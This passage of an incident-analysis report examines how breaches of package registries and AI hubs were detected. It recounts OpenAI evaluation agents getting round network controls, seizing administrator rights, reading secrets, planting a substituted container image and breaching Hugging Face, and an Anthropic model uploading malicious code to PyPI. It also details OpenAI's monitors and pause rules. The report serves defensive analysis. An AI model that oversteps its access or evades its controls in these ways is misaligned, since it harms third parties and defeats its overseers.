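Further warnings had come on 6 July, when the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, and on 9 July, when OpenAI's network controls refused an agent's connection to the internet before the agent found another way out. Refusals like these are especially useful just after a clean-up, because they may show that the intruder is still trying. A team could reasonably check every one for a week or two, even if it would normally ignore them.

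Agents regained administrator rights on Artifactory on 13 July. OpenAI describes no alert from its own systems between the restart and 19 July, a period that includes the whole intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

At 12:03 on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by Artifactory's roles, which are sets of cloud permissions that a program can use. The alert came from the control plane, where a package server's roles should make fairly regular calls, so this is a good place to compare calls against a baseline. OpenAI doesn't report which call was unusual or how the tool scored it.

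The agents did some of their worst damage inside OpenAI before responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They took full control of the machine beneath Artifactory at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning. During the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, which a rule about new administrators could have detected.

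Investigators found the link to Hugging Face in files the agents had left in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already revoked. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the storage account, along with the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The credentials alone might have been a coincidence, since thieves share stolen credentials, but the server's name pointed directly to OpenAI.

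OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first found that name. If Hugging Face had found it by 17 July, when OpenAI asked about its own data, the two companies could have made the connection then by comparing a few details. OpenAI might then have stopped the evaluation before the damage of 19 July.

In its first public statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the activity on 19 July, but Hugging Face had cut off the agents six days earlier.

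### The substituted container image

Some agents also attempted a supply-chain attack inside OpenAI. Beginning on 9 July, they got Artifactory to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one from the CyberGym benchmark. Any machine that then requested the trusted image could have received theirs and run it automatically.

OpenAI confirmed that the substitution succeeded, but found no evidence that any run fetched or executed the image. Wijk and colleagues reached a similar result from the transcripts. Agents seemed to have put altered images in the cache and tried to get Artifactory to serve them, but the reviewers never saw this succeed. Their data came from OpenAI and covered events only up to 13 July, so they can't confirm what happened later. OpenAI doesn't describe which records it checked. Download logs on Artifactory would be weaker evidence than records from the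 machines that run the containers, because agents had administrator rights there.

OpenAI reports no alert about the image itself and does not say when investigators found the substitution. They probably found it between 19 and 25 July, 10 to 16 days after it began, while working backwards through the agents' files. The agents had placed the parts of their image in the Organization 1 account, which OpenAI identified only after the alert of 19 July. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), a copy of the public record of the software flaw involved, credits an OpenAI researcher and shows that JFrog reserved an identifier for the flaw on 25 July.

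Regular checks of cached images' digests, like the check Hugging Face ran on its own images after the intrusion, could have found it much sooner. The proxy's operators would also need the publisher's older digests, since a cache may legitimately hold last month's version. Requesting an image by its exact digest rather than by name also prevents a run from accepting a substitute.

The flaw scores only 5.3 out of 10 for severity, so a company that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first might leave this one for weeks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*.

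### Was detection the problem?

Detection failed twice. On 26 June nobody learned of the new administrators, and between 8 and 19 July no alert led anyone to discover the agents' renewed internet access, the altered image or the second takeover. Better rules for Artifactory's own events would probably have helped both times.

The June alert was misinterpreted. It arrived at most 28 hours after the takeover, a person read it, and the investigation found the right facts, so more sensitive detectors would have added little that day. The late-May observation is a clearer case of poor escalation, because a team saw agents break two restrictions but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know what that meant.

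It is harder to judge who was responsible for responding. A security team normally decides whether a server is safe, and researchers decide whether an evaluation is running properly. Here the evaluation was attacking the server, so the two questions were the same. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its usual incident categories, and plans to specify which teams must respond. It also plans to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this wasn't clear enough in July.

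### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is introducing a common standard for monitoring identity, network and control-plane events across its research systems. It is also adding sensors to individual machines and setting tripwires, and it will use automated probes to test whether its controls work. These changes address the lack of alerts after the restart. OpenAI has not published any results from them.

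Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons through a task, during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not during these evaluations. It now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so it was partly testing them on cases it already knew. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. An alert a day before the breach would have come about 13 days after the one staff received on 27 June. Whether an earlier page prevents anything depends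 on how the person who answers it responds.

The new response rule is therefore at least as important as the monitors. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. People still have to order this pause, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes it as automatic. OpenAI is working on a system that stops an evaluation if nobody answers an alert.

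A pause within 30 minutes on 19 July would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because staff could have decided that the scanning was expected and closed the alert as harmless. OpenAI is also developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. The June findings match both, so under such a list the on-call staff would have had to escalate the case even if they thought they understood it.

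Both rules will be burdensome if false alarms are common. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert on 1 run in 10,000, an evaluation with 30,000 runs would page someone three times on average.

### What critics still want to know

Criticism began before OpenAI had published many details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions in July because the investigation was still under way. The August report answered many of those questions. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes from it that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and complains that the report omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. The criticism of the monitoring is fair for mid-July but less so for June, when the monitoring worked and people dismissed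 the result.

Horatau argues that most of the failures were ordinary ones that many companies would recognise, such as putting a shared service with internet access inside an isolated environment. He also criticises the early July clean-up for leaving behind material that agents used to regain control on 19 July, but he is probably wrong about this. The rebuild had wiped the server's stored files, and agents didn't steal the signing key they used until 13 July. The material survived because OpenAI hadn't noticed the second takeover and so hadn't cleaned up after it.

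CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI seeking further details, and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and that the internal model that drove the intrusion was never put on the market. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

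OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the accompanying post, published the same day, it writes that they "should have". The post's wording fits the June alert better, since staff already had the important facts.

No independent reviewer has published an assessment of the decision to let the run continue. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings, but the METR and Redwood review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

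## Who noticed first in other intrusions into registries and hubs?

When intruders have published malicious releases of popular packages, people outside the registry have usually noticed first. Platforms' staff have a mixed record of noticing intrusions into internal systems. They have detected some misuse of stolen keys, but in one case nobody noticed a changed administrator password for more than 11 days. The table compares eight incidents that somebody directly involved has reported on publicly.

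| Incident | First sign | Who noticed | Time to detection | What investigators could establish later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm's cloud systems, April 2022 | Someone misused an Amazon key | GitHub, which owns npm | Not published | No package had changed, but the intruder had copied about 100,000 users' login details |
| Hugging Face Spaces, May 2024 | Not published | Hugging Face | Not published | Someone might have read some stored secrets |
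| Ultralytics on PyPI, December 2024 | Google blocked a user's account for mining cryptocurrency | Google's abuse detection, then users | About 3 hours | How the intruder had published each round of releases |
| Grafana Labs, April 2025 | Someone tried a planted Amazon key | Grafana Labs | Not published | No changes to code and no access to production |
| RubyGems.org's Amazon account, September 2025 | A former operator reported that he still had access | The former operator | 11.5 days | When and from where someone had logged in, but not everything they had done |
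| LiteLLM on PyPI, March 2026 | A laptop froze | A user | About 1.3 hours to the first report | The source repository had no matching release |
| Grafana Labs' source code, May 2026 | An extortion demand | The intruder | 43 hours after copying began | The intruder had copied the code but not altered what users receive |
| A package that an Anthropic model uploaded to PyPI, disclosed July 2026 | Scanners flagged it | Automated scanners | Within about an hour | 15 real systems had run it |

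### Malicious releases

In December 2024, an intruder hid a cryptocurrency miner in version 8.3.41 of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for recognising objects in images. According to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the release appeared at 20:51 UTC on 4 December. At 23:46, a user of Google Colab, a service that runs people's code on Google's computers, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining. Google's detector had correctly recognised the mining, but the account belonged to a victim.

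At 05:34 the next morning, another user reported that the package on PyPI didn't match the source code on GitHub. This user had found the malicious code by comparing the two, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. The release stayed on PyPI until 09:15, more than 12 hours after it appeared.

This attack was unusually easy to notice because mining kept victims' processors running at full load. A program that copied a few passwords and then stopped would have used very little processing power.

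The intruder published two more releases on 7 December. A security researcher publicly identified both as malicious a little over two hours after the first appeared, but they stayed on PyPI for another six hours.

PyPI's records were more useful for the investigation than for detection. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that provenance and Sigstore's public log proved that the project's own build workflow had published the first releases. Investigators could then rule out a stolen publishing token for those releases and look for the fault in the source code or the build. The releases of 7 December had no provenance and matched no activity in the source repository. The intruder had uploaded them with an old token that the project had never revoked. This evidence was available as soon as the releases appeared, but PyPI mentions no alert based on it.

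LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many language models, has 15 to 20 million installs a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers with a stolen token published two versions that collected passwords and other credentials. An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch noticed because a laptop froze. A bug made the malware start copies of itself, and about 11,000 processes were running when the engineer forced the laptop to restart at 11:09 UTC, 17 minutes after the attackers published version 1.82.8.

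FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude first concluded that the strange commands were not malware and had probably come from Claude Code itself. It later attributed them to an update to the engineer's code editor. The engineer kept asking, and at 11:40 Claude identified the malicious file. By 11:58 they had downloaded a fresh copy to confirm that PyPI was still distributing the malware, and the engineer had reported it.

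Claude's first answers were wrong but reasonable, because most runaway processes come from ordinary bugs and very few people are the first to discover an attack. Claude changed its mind because of evidence in the installed packages, which it hadn't yet searched when it gave those answers. A triage system that acted on the first answer would have closed a real alert.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes after that. FutureSearch sent its report 66 minutes after version 1.82.8 appeared, so PyPI presumably counts from the other malicious version, 1.82.7. The two versions had more than 119,000 downloads before the quarantine. If the downloads were evenly spread over that time, about 62,000 would have come before the first report.

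Trend Micro (2026) attributes the discovery to the bug. A related attack gives a rough idea of how long a better-written version would have lasted. The attackers also used credentials from the same earlier compromise to publish malicious releases of the telnyx package, and the first report came 1 hour 45 minutes later. This is weak evidence, because researchers may already have been looking for more releases from the same attackers.

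PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically, but the quarantine came 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, a longer delay than for LiteLLM. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from people it trusts, and it has to wait for enough of these reports before it can quarantine a package without a decision by staff.

Intruders can also interfere with users' warnings. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the public discussion of the malware while hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. Similarly, the axios attacker deleted warnings. Users therefore need a way to report malware directly to the registry. PyPI has one, and 13 people used it to report LiteLLM.

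Scanners responded at least as quickly when one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity evaluation. Automated scanners got the package removed about an hour after publication, according to Willison (2026). By then, 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company that installs packages to scan them, and the malware sent credentials from that system back to Claude. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, adds that the company was not StepSecurity, which also monitors packages. Companies that run suspicious packages need to keep real credentials off the machines they use to run them.

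Anthropic learned that its model was responsible from a review of evaluation transcripts, not from the package's removal, and reported the case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later wrote that the model had gone to extensive lengths to upload the package, so the transcripts probably contained warning signs before the upload. A monitor that read them during the evaluation might have prevented the upload.

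### Stolen tokens and a changed password

The npm intrusion of 2022 began when attackers stole access tokens that GitHub users had granted to two outside services, Heroku and Travis CI. They used the tokens to list the private repositories of selected organisations and copy some of them. An Amazon key in npm's private repositories gave the attackers access to npm's cloud systems.

According to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), its security team noticed the misuse of this key on 12 April but discovered the wider theft of tokens only on the evening of 13 April. The team eventually found that the attackers had downloaded private repositories from dozens of organisations. GitHub mentions no earlier alert about those downloads. Each download used a valid token for something it allowed, and many legitimate services copy private repositories all day, so a new use of a cloud key in production probably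 stood out more.

GitHub has not published the date the intrusion began, so outsiders cannot calculate its dwell time. One of the stolen files listed private packages as of 10 April, so the intruder must have copied it on or after that date.

The case at RubyGems.org, the main package registry for the Ruby language, is partly disputed. On 18 September 2025, Ruby Central, which runs the registry, told its long-time operator André Arko that it was ending his access, but it did not change the password of the root account, which has full control over the registry's Amazon cloud systems. Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025) states that someone logged in to this account at 04:34 UTC the next day, changed the password a minute later and then reduced other administrators' permissions.

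Ruby Central learned of this only on 30 September, when Arko emailed to say that he still had access. A blog post with screenshots followed seven minutes later. Staff tried to log in to the root account and found that their password no longer worked. They regained control about an hour after the email.

Ruby Central describes the logins as unauthorised. Arko (2025), in *The RubyGems “security incident”*, replies that he was the engineer on call and had seen colleagues' permissions disappear, reappear and disappear again. He writes that he feared someone had hijacked an account, so he locked the Amazon account to protect the service and left it under a Ruby Central email address. He also says he reported his remaining access himself.

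Whichever account is right, an unexpected change of the root password should have paged someone immediately. Organisations seldom change that password, and the few people allowed to change it can confirm in minutes whether one of them did. Ruby Central later added alerts for root logins and password changes. Like the creation of new administrator accounts inside OpenAI, the password change was a rare, high-privilege event that a simple rule could have caught without a statistical baseline.

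### What the logs could prove later

Investigators can often rule out tampering long after an intrusion because they can still check the files. Copying is harder to rule out because reading a file doesn't change it, so if the logs are incomplete, there may be no other evidence that someone read it.

On 15 April 2022, GitHub assessed that the npm attacker had not gained access to any user account data. GitHub's *npm security update* (2022), published six weeks later, reported that the attacker had copied a database backup with the usernames, email addresses and password hashes of about 100,000 users. GitHub's conclusion that no packages had changed held up much better. Its investigators had analysed the logs and also checked the hash of every version of every package. The hash check, like the similar checks at Hugging Face in July 2026, works only if the intruder couldn't alter the expected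 hashes.

In March 2026, Ruby Central announced that a full independent audit of RubyGems.org had been inconclusive because important logs were no longer available. The logs had initially looked sufficient, since Amazon's records included the time of each root login, the city it came from and many of the actions that followed. In October 2025, Ruby Central had written that nobody had accessed or transferred users' personal information.

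Arko (2026), in *Towards an Amicable Resolution with Ruby Central*, emphasises that three audits found no evidence of compromised data, accounts or packages. That result could still be inconclusive. Copying probably didn't happen if complete logs show no sign of it, but if the relevant logs are missing, the failure to find copying is weak evidence either way, including about Arko.

In July 2026 the same registry disclosed another example, a fault that could give one user's API key, which lets software act as that user, to somebody else for up to an hour. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) reports no sign of misuse in the logs, but says they cover only a recent period. The fault had affected every version of the registry's client software until December 2020, so the logs can't show whether anyone misused a key several years ago.

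There is even less information about the 2024 intrusion into Hugging Face. The company's *Space secrets leak disclosure* confirms unauthorised access to the Spaces platform, but reports only "suspicions" that someone had read some of the secrets that users store for their programs. It doesn't identify the first signal of the intrusion or when the access began. The number of affected users was still unconfirmed when ITPro published *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*.

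As one of its repairs, Hugging Face removed tokens that belonged to whole organisations and wrote that this would make actions easier to trace. This suggests that these tokens may have made the access difficult to trace. OpenAI had the same problem with the credential that its evaluation runs shared.

Keeping more logs also creates a risk, because logs can contain secrets. During separate work in 2022, GitHub found npm access tokens and a few passwords in plain text in its internal logs. It deleted those logs before the attack on npm. Otherwise, an intruder who reached them could have used the credentials to take over more accounts. A hub that keeps records for years therefore needs to remove secrets from them first. It can store hashes of tokens instead, as GitHub's audit log does.

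### The planted key at Grafana Labs

Grafana Labs makes software for monitoring computer systems. On Saturday 26 April 2025, an intruder used a flaw in one of its automated GitHub workflows to steal several credentials, including an Amazon key that the company had planted as a canary token. The intruder then ran a program called TruffleHog to test which of the stolen credentials worked, and the program tried the planted key.

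According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), the security team received an alert in its chat software immediately, and the company contained the intrusion within minutes. Grafana Labs has staff in many time zones, so some were already working. The team could also tell from the token where the intruder had got in, because the company had planted different tokens in different places.

The program had tested the key by calling GetCallerIdentity, the Amazon function covered by one of Elastic's rules. Legitimate programs can trigger that rule, but they have no reason to use a canary token, so almost every harmless alert from a token comes from a curious person or an automatic scan.

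Suppose that a company has one intrusion a year, that the intruder has a 50% chance of trying a canary token, and that staff accidentally set off five tokens a year. The company can expect 5.5 alerts a year, of which 0.5 are real, so precision is only 9%, but there are few enough alerts to page someone for each one. The call-count detector on the earlier invented platform raised 8,760 false alerts a year. Its false alerts also increase with every new program and user, whereas extra traffic has little effect on a key that nobody uses.

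Before Grafana Labs told its staff about the tokens, a handful of people accidentally set some off while looking around. The security team asked them why they had used the credentials. Telling staff reduces these accidents but may warn a dishonest employee. If an announcement reduced the five accidents in the example to one, a third of alerts would be real. Grafana Labs advises against placing many tokens in public repositories, because automatic scanners looking for leaked keys will find and test them.

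The main weakness of canary tokens is that they raise an alert only if an intruder tries them. TruffleHog recognises some free canary tokens without contacting Amazon, so those would have raised no alert. A thief who already has one working publishing token does not need to test others. Canary tokens are therefore better at catching intruders who collect credentials inside a company than those who use a single stolen token on a public registry.

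After the alert, Grafana Labs spent 16 days checking that the intruder had done nothing else. According to its *Grafana security update* (2025), investigators reviewed every code change in the company's public and private repositories, verified its containers and searched its logs for unusual access. They found no altered code and no access to production. The intruder had deleted some of their activity from GitHub, which would have been a bigger problem if the company had relied on GitHub's pages alone.

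Grafana Labs fared much worse a year later. On 11 May 2026, malicious code from an attack on npm packages ran on its build machines and stole credentials. The company detected this the same day and replaced the credentials it thought the attackers had taken, but missed one. Attackers used that credential to make an unauthorised code change at 07:21 UTC on 14 May and began copying repositories at 13:28, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

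Grafana Labs first learned about the copying from the attackers. They published an extortion demand at 20:57 on 15 May, and the security team became aware of it at 08:30 the next morning, 43 hours after the copying began. It took another nine hours to confirm the attackers' claim.

Grafana Labs detected the first part of the intrusion quickly, but staff wrongly judged one workflow to be unaffected (Grafana Labs, 2026). The incomplete clean-up allowed a second part, which the company's alerts did not reveal. Its review mentions no canary alert. The attackers wanted the repositories themselves, and canary keys planted in a repository raise an alert only when someone tries to use them, not when the repository is copied.

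The company's own timeline shows that staff found and reversed code changes made by accounts linked to the attackers, although the company also stated that its code was not altered. Mandiant, the security company that checked the investigation, reported more narrowly that it found no tampering in the public organisations or in production repositories delivered to users. The statements are consistent if the attackers changed only internal repositories.

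### Are these cases typical?

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report from Google's Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of intrusion investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, which is the time from the start of an intrusion to its detection, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

Mandiant also counts who gave the first warning:

| First warning came from | All intrusions, 2025 | Ransomware, 2025 |
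|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| Someone outside | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The share of intrusions that organisations detected themselves rose from 43% in 2024. In ransomware cases, attackers often give the first warning because they have to contact the victim to demand money. The extortion at Grafana Labs in 2026 fits this pattern. A summary on longform.social gives a median dwell time of nine days when organisations found the intrusion themselves, compared with 25 days when an outsider told them.

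Somebody noticed each of the malicious releases above within hours. A popular release runs on thousands of strangers' computers at once, and one of those strangers is likely to notice something. Registries themselves probably aren't much better at detection than other organisations. When an intruder quietly reads a private database, outsiders have little chance to notice. The RubyGems.org case, at 11.5 days, is much closer to Mandiant's median.

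The choice of starting point also makes detection of bad releases look faster. PyPI counts from the upload, although the intruder must have gained access earlier. In Snyk's timeline of the Ultralytics attack, the attacker's first activity is an experiment at 22:28 on 3 December. Counted from then, the first sign came after about 25 hours instead of three. Mandiant's dwell times cover whole intrusions, so it is misleading to compare them directly with the time a bad release stays undetected.

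Eight selected incidents are too few to estimate how often platforms detect intrusions themselves. The classification is also uncertain. In Mandiant's terms, Arko's email would be a warning from an attacker if Ruby Central's account is right, but from an outsider if Arko's is.

### The intrusions missing from the record

Dwell times cover only detected intrusions. Mandiant's 52% is likewise the share of detected intrusions that organisations found themselves. If one intrusion went undetected for every one detected, organisations would have found only 26% of all intrusions themselves. Nobody knows the real ratio of undetected to detected intrusions, and it may be quite different for hubs than for banks or hospitals.

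The omission can even make better detection look worse. Suppose a hub has suffered 20 intrusions, nine noisy and 11 quiet. It found all the noisy ones after a day each and two of the quiet ones after 60 days each, so its median dwell time is one day. A new detector then finds eight more of the quiet ones, also after 60 days each. The hub has now detected 19 of the 20 intrusions instead of 11, but its median dwell time has risen to 60 days.

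The rise in Mandiant's median from 11 days to 14 could therefore mean that defenders became slower, that they found more old intrusions, or that the kinds of attack changed. Mandiant describes a growing difference between criminals who act quickly and spies who try to stay hidden as long as possible. A few more investigations of spies would raise the median even if detectors worked as well as before.

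Mandiant's figures also cover only the cases it investigates. A company that catches a stolen token within five minutes has little reason to hire outside investigators, so the figures probably underrepresent quick internal detections.

Published incident reports have a different bias. A registry can hardly keep a malicious release of a popular package secret, because anyone may have downloaded it and users often discuss it in public before the registry responds. A company that finds an intruder in its private systems has more choice about what to disclose, unless the law or a contract requires disclosure. Hugging Face, for example, published a full timeline in July 2026 but only a few paragraphs in 2024. The public cases therefore probably overrepresent intrusions that outsiders noticed, compared with those that a platform stopped quietly.

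Companies also choose which details to publish. Grafana Labs described its canary tokens at length four months after they caught an intruder, in an article that also promoted its alerting software. A company whose tokens never caught anyone would be much less likely to write about them. The article is still good evidence that canary tokens can catch a real intruder, but it can't show how often intruders get past them.
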